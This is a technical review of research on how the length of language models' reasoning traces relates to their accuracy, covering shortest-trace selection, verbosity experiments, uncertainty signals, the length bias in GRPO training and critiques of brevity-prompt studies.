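The paper's summary describes the shortest trace as "up to 34.5% more accurate" than the longest, but the table shows that the difference is 34.5 percentage points. In relative terms, LN-Super-49B's shortest traces were right more than twice as often as its longest.

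These figures are stronger evidence that choosing the longest trace lowers accuracy than that choosing the shortest raises it. For three of the four models, choosing the shortest trace instead of a random one solved only two to five more problems out of 90, while choosing the longest solved 11 to 17 fewer. In four of 16 cases on individual tests, which included the science test GPQA Diamond, the shortest trace did worse than a random one, though sometimes only slightly.

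Hard questions still needed longer traces. Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. LN-Super-49B's right answers to the hardest third of the maths problems averaged 12,400 tokens, more than its wrong answers to the easiest third (11,100). A fixed length cut-off would therefore reject many right answers to hard problems. On the hardest third of the science questions, right traces were at least as long as wrong ones in all four models. Lucky guesses could contribute to this, because the test is multiple choice and a right guess may take as many tokens as a wrong one.

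### Stopping when the first few traces finish

Hassid and colleagues used the pattern to design a method called short-*m*@*k*. It starts *k* attempts at once and stops them all when the first *m* have finished reasoning. It then returns the most common answer among those *m*, using the shortest trace to break ties. Suppose five attempts at the divisor problem are running and the first three to finish give 7, 21 and 21, in that order. The method returns 21 if *m* is 3 and 7 if *m* is 1.

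Majority voting among all *k* attempts has to wait for the slowest. On the maths tests, taking only the first finished trace worked well when the token budget was small. LN-Super-49B reached 57% accuracy this way with about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed. For the other three models, majority voting became more accurate once the budget passed 45,000 to 100,000 tokens per question.

Voting among the first three attempts to finish was more accurate than voting among all of them at every budget tested. The gain was about two percentage points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens and four for R1-670B at 100,000. With five attempts, R1-32B also answered 33% sooner. Adding attempts slows a full vote, because one of them is more likely to be very long, but it speeds up short-*m*@*k*, which waits only for the first *m* to finish.

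Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *First Finish Search*, tested the version that takes only the first finished trace, with four attempts per question. Across two models and four tests, it beat majority voting in four of the eight comparisons, and it used 32% fewer tokens with one model and 21% fewer with the other. Some of the differences are very uncertain. Its largest loss, 13.3 points, was a difference of two problems on a test of 15.

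Both methods choose among traces that the model wrote without pressure to be brief, so their success is not evidence that telling a model to be brief would help.

### When an answer is too short

Agarwal and colleagues also derive the chance that a trace of a given length is right. Let *α* be the share of attempts that are right. Suppose the lengths of right and wrong attempts follow bell curves with means *μ*R and *μ*W and standard deviations *σ*R and *σ*W. For a trace of length *x*:

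P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*) × (*σ*R/*σ*W) × exp(½(*z*R² − *z*W²)))

Here *z*R is (*x* − *μ*R)/*σ*R, the distance of the trace from the average right one in standard deviations, and *z*W is the equivalent for wrong ones. Suppose 60% of attempts are right, with means of 10,000 tokens for right attempts and 14,000 for wrong ones:

| Length of trace | Chance of being right if both SDs are 4,000 | Chance of being right if the SDs are 3,000 (right) and 5,000 (wrong) |
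|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 95% | 56% |
| 8,000 tokens | 80% | 80% |
| 16,000 tokens | 36% | 27% |

If right and wrong attempts vary equally in length, the shortest trace is always the most likely to be right. Agarwal and colleagues justify their method with roughly this case. If wrong attempts vary more, because some stop too soon and others run on, the traces most likely to be right are a little shorter than the average right attempt, and very short traces are less reliable.

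In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same questions by three Qwen3 models. For each question, they measured how many standard deviations each attempt's length was from the average length of the correct attempts. On questions that a model got right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below that average and lower for attempts that were much shorter or longer. On easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length.

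Some of these results follow from the method. Accuracy has little room to vary in groups of questions where it is above 75% or below 25%. Measuring length relative to the average correct answer also tends to put the peak near zero. But accuracy drops for very short answers, which is a good reason not to assume the shortest attempt is the best.

### Longer wording of the same plan

Two answers to the same question can differ in reasoning as well as length, since one may use a single method and the other three. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate the amount of text from the reasoning in it, first by comparing a model's own answers and then by rewriting them.

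For the first part, they sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Software masked the numbers, then a language model judged whether the plans matched. Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked 6,065 of the pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the longer answer minus that of the shorter on MATH500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

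| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (5) | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models (13; 14 in the recheck) | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training (5) | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Extra length barely changed accuracy for the independently trained reasoning models, which include Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The difference was −0.5 points, or one fewer right answer in 200. Extra length slightly helped the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. It also helped some models without reasoning training on the easier arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

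Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer can affect these figures. If 400 pairs include 20 in which only the longer answer is right and 22 in which only the shorter one is, the difference is −0.5 points. If the judge rejects such a pair because an error makes the two plans look different, a real effect of length could disappear from the results. Masking the numbers reduces this risk. The recheck found no sign that a lenient first judge had inflated the DeepSeek result.

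Across unpaired answers from Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252. When paired answers shared a plan, the correlation nearly disappeared. Wang and Reid conclude that differences in plan had made length look harmful. However, the answers in each pair also share a question, so some of the change could come from removing differences in question difficulty. Wang and Reid do not report a comparison of pairs that share a question but not a plan, which would show how much the plan matters.

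Longer answers that won did not add elaboration or restatement more often than longer answers that lost. The winners did more often add a check of a result, both for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and for the independently trained reasoning models.

### Rewriting the working

In the second part, Wang and Reid took the reasoning that four models wrote on eight tests and had language models rewrite it in a concise and a verbose version. Both versions were meant to keep the same facts, operations and intermediate results. A model judge checked every rewrite, and a separate program also checked the rewrites for the arithmetic and algebra tests. The tested model then received the question and one version, with the numbers masked, and had to complete the words "The answer is".

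The verbose version did better in 25 of the 32 model-test combinations according to at least one of the two checks, and in 20 according to the model judge alone. Under the judge, gains were typically 1 to 4 points, but results ranged from a 20.6-point loss for Qwen3-30B on a coin-flip tracking task to a 27.6-point gain for OLMo-2-7B on a letter-joining task. Six of the judge's results were significantly negative.

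Masking the numbers probably favours the verbose version, because a concise line such as "6 + 8 = 14" becomes three placeholders and two symbols, whereas a sentence about a boy getting more toys keeps its meaning. When Wang and Reid masked the numbers more thoroughly, the median gain on four arithmetic tests grew to 3.24 times its previous size. They take this as evidence that the model uses the prose itself. It also means that the usual gain of 1 to 4 points may overstate the gain for ordinary working, where the numbers are visible.

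The quality of the content also mattered. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from its own verbose rewrites and 4.1 from those of the stronger Qwen3-32B, although the stronger model's rewrites were also longer. The conference version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* adds an experiment with quiz questions. Naming a possible answer in the working made the model much more likely to give it, so extra text helped if that answer was right and hurt if it was wrong.

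A separate experiment tested whether extra words help regardless of their content. Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B write out correct solutions to GSM8K problems at several lengths, this time without masking the numbers. They also padded the concise version, which averaged 19 words, with fluent but irrelevant text until it averaged about 119. If length alone caused the gain, the padded version should have done nearly as well as a real explanation of about 139 words.

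All six models were more accurate with the real explanation than with the filler, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid conclude that filler recovers none of the gain from verbose working, which holds for five of the models. The exception is Mistral-7B, which gained 4.9 points from filler, about a sixth of its gain from the real explanation. In another test, cutting a model's own working from about 300 words to 27 while keeping its steps had no detectable effect on accuracy, although a test of 300 cases could miss a loss of a few points.

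### Failed attempts inside long answers

The results of Hassid and colleagues are compatible with those of Wang and Reid because the two studies compared different kinds of long answer. Suppose a model solves the divisor problem by Euclid's method in 60 words. A second attempt takes the same steps but explains each division, in 120 words. A third tries to factorise both numbers, misses a factor, notices that something is wrong and starts again, taking 300 words. Wang and Reid's pairs resemble the first two attempts. The longest of 20 traces is more likely to resemble the third, where the extra length indicates that the model had difficulty with the problem.

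Counts of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction, support this explanation. Hassid and colleagues found that LN-Super-49B's correct traces on the maths tests contained an average of 106 such words, while its wrong traces contained 269. Wrong traces are longer, so they have more room for these words, but the difference remained in most comparisons of traces of similar length, except in R1-670B.

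Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied where revisions occur in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B. Traces that ended correctly often had an early correction, while wrong traces had more clusters of revisions, especially near the end. But they pooled traces from 60 problems, so differences in difficulty between problems may explain some of this pattern.

Feng and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing traces within each question. They had a language model map every trace and mark the steps in abandoned attempts. Shorter traces were more accurate for most of their ten models, but traces with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more accurate for all ten, on both maths and science questions. When choosing among 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 question, picking the trace with the smallest share of abandoned steps raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over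 a random choice. Picking the shortest trace generally helped less, and did not help GPT-OSS 120B.

They then tested whether abandoned attempts themselves do harm. They took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed attempt, and had the model continue from there with and without that attempt. Removing it raised the share of correct continuations by about 8 to 14 percentage points, so the model's earlier mistakes were still affecting its later reasoning. The effect may be smaller in traces generally, because failed attempts are probably more misleading in traces that ended wrong than in those where the model recovered.

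## Finding out why wrong answers run long

Reasoning models tend to write more when they are wrong, even when attempts at the same question are compared, so question difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and each would need different evidence to support it.

| Possible cause | How it would make wrong answers longer | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
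| Uncertainty | The model writes more when it gives several answers similar probabilities | On the same question, long wrong answers contain less certain token choices than short right ones |
| Question difficulty | Hard questions need more working and produce more errors | The gap in length shrinks or disappears among equally hard questions |
| An early mistake | A mistake sends the model down a path that takes more text | Wrong attempts need more text after the mistake than right attempts need from the same point |
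| Training | The training formula discourages long wrong answers less than short ones | The gap is smaller when the same model trains without that part of the formula |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a hard question may make the model uncertain, so signs of uncertainty in long answers do not rule out difficulty as the underlying cause.

### Uncertainty in answers of a few words

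In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) offered an early explanation based on uncertainty. They gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from five datasets with reference answers of one to three words. The prompt asked the models to answer as concisely as they could, in a single phrase if possible. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose.

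Verbose responses did worse than concise ones in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. On average, concise responses contained 54.5% of the words in the reference answer, and verbose ones contained 42.5%. This measure, recall, tends to favour longer responses, so it probably understates the gap. Many of the verbose responses repeated the question, listed several possible answers or stayed vague. For example, one model was asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items and replied that it was very large.

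Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first token explains much of why wrong answers run long. Suppose a model is fairly confident in its answer and gives "3029" a probability of 0.8 as its opening. It will usually write the number and stop. If it is uncertain, it may divide the same probability among a dozen numbers, leaving none above 0.1. The word "The", which could come before any of them, might then be the most likely opening at 0.2. Since "The" is not an answer by itself, the response has to continue.

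Uncertainty rose with response length in the four models where it was measured. The measure for the three open models was perplexity, which is based on the average probability per token and so does not rise simply because a response has more tokens. The evidence about the first token is much more limited, because it comes from the probabilities behind a few example responses, without a count of how often the pattern occurs.

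These comparisons are also between different questions, so harder questions could cause both the uncertainty and the longer responses. A cleaner test would ask a model the same question with and without the passage that contains the answer, then check whether removing the passage makes its responses longer.

### Trace length and stated confidence

In work presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Devic and colleagues looked for a similar link in reasoning traces. They tested six reasoning models on ten datasets in subjects such as medicine, science and trivia, with 1,000 questions from most of them. They also prompted each model for its confidence in three ways: as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, and as its five best guesses with a confidence for each.

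The table gives each signal's AUROC, averaged over the datasets and prompts. Devic and colleagues multiply AUROC by 100, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Stated confidence | Shortness of trace | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 68.5 | 60.1 | 68.4 |
| iw-SFT-32B | 72.5 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
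| Skywork-OR1-32B | 72.6 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 69.8 | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 61.4 | 56.6 | 62.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | 65.4 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 64.9 |

In all six reasoning models, trace length predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence did. The two signals differed enough to be worth combining. Devic and colleagues rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them. Among the four larger reasoning models, the sum predicted correctness better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Trace length predicted correctness just as well when the prompt did not mention confidence, so the request for self-assessment does not explain the link.

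The paper's figures of 60.1 and 56.6 for the two ordinary models show a weak length signal before reasoning training, although the paper describes it as absent. Later research has challenged the claim that reasoning training creates the signal. The signal also varied widely between datasets. With the phrase prompt, OpenThinker2's AUROC was 85.1 on trivia questions but 59.6 on SuperGPQA, a hard test of graduate-level knowledge.

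The main runs stopped each response at 4,096 tokens, which could inflate these figures if many truncated answers counted as wrong. This effect seems small. Doubling the limit to 8,192 tokens lowered the AUROC from 73.5 to 72.8 for OpenThinker2 and from 72.0 to 69.3 for Skywork-OR1, although those runs also used more random sampling.

### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues attribute much of the length signal to "forking" tokens, which tend to appear at points where the text could easily have gone another way. They identify these tokens by their entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

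entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. A forking token, such as "maybe" or "wait", is one that the model usually writes when the entropy is high.

For each dataset, Devic and colleagues took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than 20 responses, and counted them in every trace. In OpenThinker2, a low count predicted a right answer with an average AUROC of 73.8, slightly better than trace length in the same runs (72.8). On trivia questions, counting only the word "maybe" gave 81.4, against 81.0 for length. But they chose "maybe" after seeing which answers were right, so it would probably do a little worse on new questions.

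These results don't show that forking tokens explain the length signal, because a longer trace contains more of almost every word. In the two reasoning models tested, the forking-token count and trace length had a median Spearman correlation well above 0.8. Adding length to the count raised OpenThinker2's AUROC only from 73.8 to 73.9, so the two measures carry nearly the same information. Devic and colleagues also tested a count of six fixed words, which again did about as well as length, but one of the six was "or", which is common in any long text.

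High entropy alone is not enough either. The 50 highest-entropy tokens had average entropies of about 1.9 to 2.3 in the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1.1 to 1.4 in Skywork-OR1. Yet counting such tokens gave an AUROC of only 58.6 for Qwen and 69.9 for Skywork-OR1.

A better test is whether wrong traces contain more hedging words than right traces of the same length. Wang estimated this with regressions that adjust for length, model and puzzle. On the H-ARC visual puzzles, wrong traces had about 0.44 more hedging words per 1,000 characters (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). On Cortes, the estimate was also positive but too imprecise to interpret, because each model made only a handful of errors. Signs of self-correction were about as frequent in wrong traces as in right ones on both tests. The H-ARC result is some evidence that uncertain wording is linked to errors independently of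 length, but it comes from only one set of puzzles.

### Mistakes that come before the extra text

Uncertainty might also result from an error. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located the first error in each wrong trace. Most failures began early, and the models then wrote many more steps that were individually plausible but built on the original error. The paper calls this an "epistemic spiral". A model could produce such a trace while assigning high probability to every token.

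*AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the best explanation for a set of observations, reports a similar order of events in eight models. Wrong traces contained more unresolved contradictions than right traces from the first steps, and more hedging and backtracking around the middle. This is consistent with early mistakes leading to later uncertainty, but hard questions could cause both, because the study compared right and wrong traces from the same dataset, not the same question.

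The position of the first mistake is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model goes wrong a tenth of the way through a trace, nine-tenths of the text will come after the mistake, however long the trace is. To tell whether the mistake added length, we need to know how much text a correct attempt at the same question needs from the same point. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, removing a failed attempt made the continuation more accurate. This shows that earlier mistakes can cause later ones, but not how much extra text they cause.

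Long reasoning could also lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found signs of this when it compared versions of a model that had learned to write at different lengths. Among the longest-writing versions, the most common answer to each question was right more often, but a growing share of individual answers differed from it, so accuracy levelled off or fell. However, training may also have changed the versions in ways other than length.

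### Questions of similar difficulty

To check whether trace length merely reflects difficulty, Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 maths questions from DeepMath-103K, each rated for difficulty by another language model. The AUROC of shortness was better than chance at every difficulty level, including the hardest. Right answers also became steadily longer as the rated difficulty rose, so difficulty affects length but does not account for the whole signal.

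This check depends on how well the ratings match the difficulty of the questions for OpenThinker2, which may differ from their difficulty for the model that rated them. Two questions could have the same rating even though one might use a theorem that is common in OpenThinker2's training data and the other a theorem that is rare there. If a rater had put the easy and hard questions of the earlier example at the same level, the AUROC within that level would be 0.81, even though it came entirely from difficulty.

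Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of difficulty, such as expert ratings or the time people need to solve a problem, might correlate better with length. The most relevant measure is probably the model's own success rate over many attempts. Still, the studies of repeated attempts at the same question are better evidence than any set of ratings against the idea that difficulty alone explains why wrong answers run long.

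Difficulty might still help explain why the signal is stronger in reasoning models, even though they answered the same questions as the ordinary models. Training may teach reasoning models to write more about questions that are hard for them, which would strengthen the link between difficulty and length.

### A training formula that favours long wrong answers

Many reasoning models learn by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its R1 models. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* responses, and a program gives each a reward *R*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a response compares its reward with the rest of the group:

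*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / SD of *R*

If half the responses are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over many questions:

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ min( *ρ*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ )

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*. The ratio *ρ*ᵢₜ is the probability of token *t* under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function removes the incentive to push this ratio further than *ε* from 1, which keeps each update small.

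The bias comes from the division by |*o*ᵢ|. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00025 if it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, training favors short ones because they receive a larger reward per token. Over many updates, this could make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer even if length had nothing to do with uncertainty or difficulty.

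Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and tested both versions on five maths benchmarks. Dr. GRPO made the wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy. They also checked five open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divide by length even though PPO's formula does not. Models trained by methods other than GRPO may therefore have the same bias.

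### How large the bias is

The effect appears small in some training runs. On 100 school arithmetic questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers were already 70 tokens longer than right ones in a reference model from early in GRPO training, and 83 tokens longer in the later GRPO model. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) changed the method to penalise long wrong answers more, but wrong answers became only 1% shorter in one test and 3% in another. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, judge the bias minor in GRPO because the effects of right and wrong answers on each update usually balance. They consider it more serious in GSPO, a related method in which right answers dominate and responses can become steadily shorter.

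The length gap between right and wrong answers can be much larger in other models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports a large gap in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO, and links it to how much the model's answers to a single question varied in length. Early in training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110% of the mean, compared with 45% in a model that had already learned from R1's reasoning. This variation matters because dividing by length favors none of the answers in a group if they are all the same length.

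Removing the division also has side effects. One alternative gives every token in the group the same weight. If a group contains one right answer of 1,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 4,000, the wrong answer has four times as much total influence on the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) calls this a coupling between length and correctness, and argues that neither this rule nor the division is fully satisfactory. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so longer answers again have more total influence. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are also noisier.

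### Training without the length term

To test whether the bias explains the length signal, Devic and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems, one with GRPO and one with Dr. GRPO. After 192 training steps, they evaluated both versions on the same ten datasets.

| | Before training | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of shortness, average | 55.8 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
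| AUROC of stated confidence, average | 61.8 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| AUROC of shortness, trivia (TriviaQA) | 53.8 | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| AUROC of shortness, census data (Folktexts) | 66.7 | 62.8 | 63.7 |

Length predicted correctness slightly better after training with Dr. GRPO, which omits the length term, than after training with GRPO. The experiment counts against the claim that length predicts correctness only because GRPO divides by it. If that were true, Dr. GRPO should not have made length more predictive than it was in the starting model.

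This comparison does not rule out a contribution from the bias. The difference between the two methods averages 0.5 points, but individual datasets differ by up to about four points in either direction. Treating the ten datasets as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to +2.7. If the true difference were at the lower end, the length term would account for more than half of GRPO's 2.7-point gain. The gain from Dr. GRPO is also uncertain. It averages 3.3 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to +6.9, and nearly half of it comes from the trivia questions. Each method was trained only once, so these intervals leave out variation between training runs.

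The experiment also gives little evidence about why length is so informative in the larger reasoning models. An AUROC of 59 is far below the 67 to 75 those models reached, so 192 steps of training did not reproduce the effect. Longer training might allow a small bias to build up. Dr. GRPO also removes two terms at once, so the effect of removing one could hide the effect of removing the other.

Skywork-OR1 provides some further evidence, because its developers trained it from R1-Distill using a version of GRPO without the length term. The AUROC of shortness is 71.5 for Skywork-OR1 and 67.2 for R1-Distill, so the signal grew stronger during training that lacked the bias. But R1-Distill had learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek's R1, and Devic and colleagues note that the original bias could have come from those traces. The other reasoning models they tested also learned from R1's traces,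 so the same doubt applies to them. A more decisive experiment would start from a model that had never seen such traces, remove only the length term, repeat the training several times, and compare the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same questions.

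## Testing whether forcing shorter answers improves accuracy

Wrong answers tend to be longer, but a length limit could either raise or lower accuracy and still be consistent with that correlation, so its effect has to be tested by experiment. In the earlier example, the model writes 200 words on easy questions and 600 on hard ones. A 200-word limit would leave the easy answers unchanged and cut 400 words from the hard ones. Accuracy would fall if those words contained steps the model needed, and rise if they led it away from answers it already had right.

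### What a fair test needs

The questions should be a whole benchmark or a random sample of one, and the model should answer every question under two prompts that are identical except that one asks for brevity. A third prompt, with an extra sentence unrelated to length, would show how much accuracy changes when researchers reword a prompt in any way.

Anyone testing a length limit should check that the answers did get shorter, because models often exceed word limits. *From Long to Short* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B adjusted the length of its answers to competition maths problems when the prompt allowed fewer steps, but tended to become less accurate as it did so. It also helps to try several limits. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested 30 models under a wide range of limits and found patterns that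 differ from those without a limit.

The last check is whether accuracy rose only because fewer answers were incomplete or lacked a stated choice. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Under the ordinary prompt, 700 answers are right, 200 are wrong, and 100 break off or never state a choice. Under the brief prompt, the counts are 750, 230 and 20. Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but among completed answers that state a choice, the share that are right falls from 78% to 77%. The brief prompt helped the model finish, which is useful, but there is no sign that it improved the reasoning.

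### Large models on 115 selected problems

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the most striking gain in accuracy. The study tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The models had 0.5 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, small models of up to 10 billion parameters did better than large ones of at least 70 billion.

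Three small and four large models then answered those 115 problems under three prompts. The first was the ordinary prompt. The second asked for under 50 words for maths, at most ten words for questions about a passage, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. The third asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Large models | Small models | Small models' lead | Median tokens, large models |
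|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 points | 197 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 points | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 7.8 points | 57 |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes by elaborating too much, and that they have an ability that shows when they answer briefly but not under ordinary prompts. The large models overtook the small ones on two benchmarks, by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on the science questions of MMLU-STEM, but these two results are based on 13 and 11 problems, respectively.

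Asking for the answer alone lowered accuracy in both groups compared with the brief prompt. The small models scored about 15 points lower than with the ordinary prompt, so some working evidently helped them. The large models stayed well above their original score, but many of them did not follow the instruction. Half of their responses to this prompt had 57 or more tokens, while a letter, a number or a "yes" takes only a few.

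BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, did not follow the general pattern, and the small models' lead rose from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that elaboration helps on these questions because the model must connect several sentences of the passage. But the paper's table of statistical tests lists a significant improvement on BoolQ of between 2 and 14 points, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. BoolQ is also the only one of the five benchmarks where responses to the selected problems were significantly longer than responses to the others (121 tokens against 104). If excess length caused the large models' failures, one would expect brevity to help most on BoolQ.

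### Regression to the mean

The way Hakim chose the problems could have produced much of the gain even if brevity had no effect. Whether a model solves a problem depends partly on its ability and partly on luck, such as how a particular wording happens to start its answer. Problems chosen because a model failed them include an unusually large number on which it was unlucky. Changing the prompt changes the luck too, so the average score on those problems rises back towards normal, which is called regression to the mean.

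Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 700 right and always gets 100 wrong. On the other 200, any given wording of the prompt has an even chance of leading it to the right answer. A researcher tries two prompts that are equally good:

| Questions | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 700 that it always gets right | 700 right | 700 right |
| 200 that depend on the wording | 100 right | 100 right |
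| 100 that it always gets wrong | 0 right | 0 right |
| All 1,000 | 800 right | 800 right |
| The 200 it failed under the first prompt | 0 right | 50 right |
| The 800 it passed under the first prompt | 800 right | 750 right |

With the second prompt, the model correctly answers 50 of the 200 questions it failed at first, which looks like a gain of 25 percentage points. It also fails 50 of the 800 questions it passed at first, but a researcher who retests only the failures will not see these losses.

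Hakim selected 115 problems on which large models did badly and small models did well. Regression to the mean should therefore raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' scores, which is what happened. Hakim argues that an incidental change would have affected both groups alike, so the difference between them is evidence that verbosity harms large models in particular. But that reasoning would hold only if the problems had been chosen without regard to which group had solved them.

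Including the ordinary prompt as a control doesn't help here, because Hakim's models always chose the most probable next token. Repeating that prompt should reproduce the original answers, including any that were wrong through bad luck. Luck usually changes in a fresh run of the control too, but here only the two new prompts could produce different answers.

Averaging over many models would reduce the role of luck in the selection. The paper reports averaging 11 large models, but its list of all 31 contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters. With four models, a single unlucky failure moves the average by 25 points, and the paper counted a lead of more than five points as a win for the small models. Two of the four "large" models in the second stage, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-67B, also fall below the paper's own threshold. Hakim reports choosing the second-stage models partly for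 how strongly they showed the problem, and therefore calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound.

It is hard to say how much of the large models' 26.3-point gain is regression to the mean. On the problems outside the selected set, large models averaged 78.7% and small ones 68.2%. If regression explained everything, a new prompt should move the large models from 40% to about 79% and the small ones from 84% to about 68%. The large models moved roughly two-thirds of that distance and the small ones only a fifth. But the brief prompt shortened the small models' responses by just 15%, compared with 60% for the large ones, so their answers may have had less chance to change.

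Hakim tested the brief prompt only on the selected problems, and a small loss on the rest would cancel the gain. A gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems is about 30 extra right answers per model, or two percentage points across all 1,485 problems. If the brief prompt lowered the large models' accuracy by just 2.2 points on the other 1,370, the overall effect would be zero. Running both prompts on the complete set would show whether brevity helps overall. A smaller test could select problems using one group of large models and compare the prompts on another, so that the first group's chance errors would not inflate the measured benefit of brevity.

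### A prompt that also asks for a letter

A second reason to doubt that brevity produced the gain is that only the brief prompt asks for a letter. The ordinary prompt for multiple-choice problems puts the question between the labels "Question" and "Answer", while the brief prompt tells the model that the question is multiple-choice and asks for "just the letter" and a sentence. The grading software marks a response wrong if it cannot find a letter, so a large model that discussed the question sensibly for 200 tokens without naming an option would fail under the ordinary prompt and might pass under the brief one with the same reasoning.

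The results by benchmark fit this explanation fairly well. The small models' lead shrank by 53 points on ARC-Easy, 43 on MMLU-STEM and 34 on CommonsenseQA, all multiple-choice tests. It did not shrink on BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". It fell by 21 points on GSM8K, where neither prompt specifies a format for the final number. That drop could be a real effect of brevity, but 13 problems are weak evidence. The software is also more likely to extract an intermediate result instead of the answer when the working is long.

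Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly, which is reassuring about the benchmarks as a whole. But the selected problems make up only 7.7% of the total, and the selection would pick out problems on which the software often misread large models' responses. Counting the unreadable and truncated responses for each prompt on these 115 problems would show how much of the gain came from fewer misreadings.

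### Concise prompts in 2024

Two earlier studies tested brevity on questions that weren't chosen because models had failed them. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, drew 100 questions at random from each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer each one ten times. One prompt told the model to think step by step and included a sample solution. The concise prompt added "Be concise" and used a shorter sample solution.

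Responses became 48.7% shorter on average. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 2.95% and GPT-4's rose by 0.25%, but neither change was statistically significant. On the two maths exams, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69%, while GPT-4 had no significant loss. Those exams supplied a fifth of the questions, so they probably account for all of GPT-3.5's small overall loss. The overall average therefore understates how much shorter answers hurt GPT-3.5's accuracy in maths and overstates the effect in medicine, where there was no noticeable loss.

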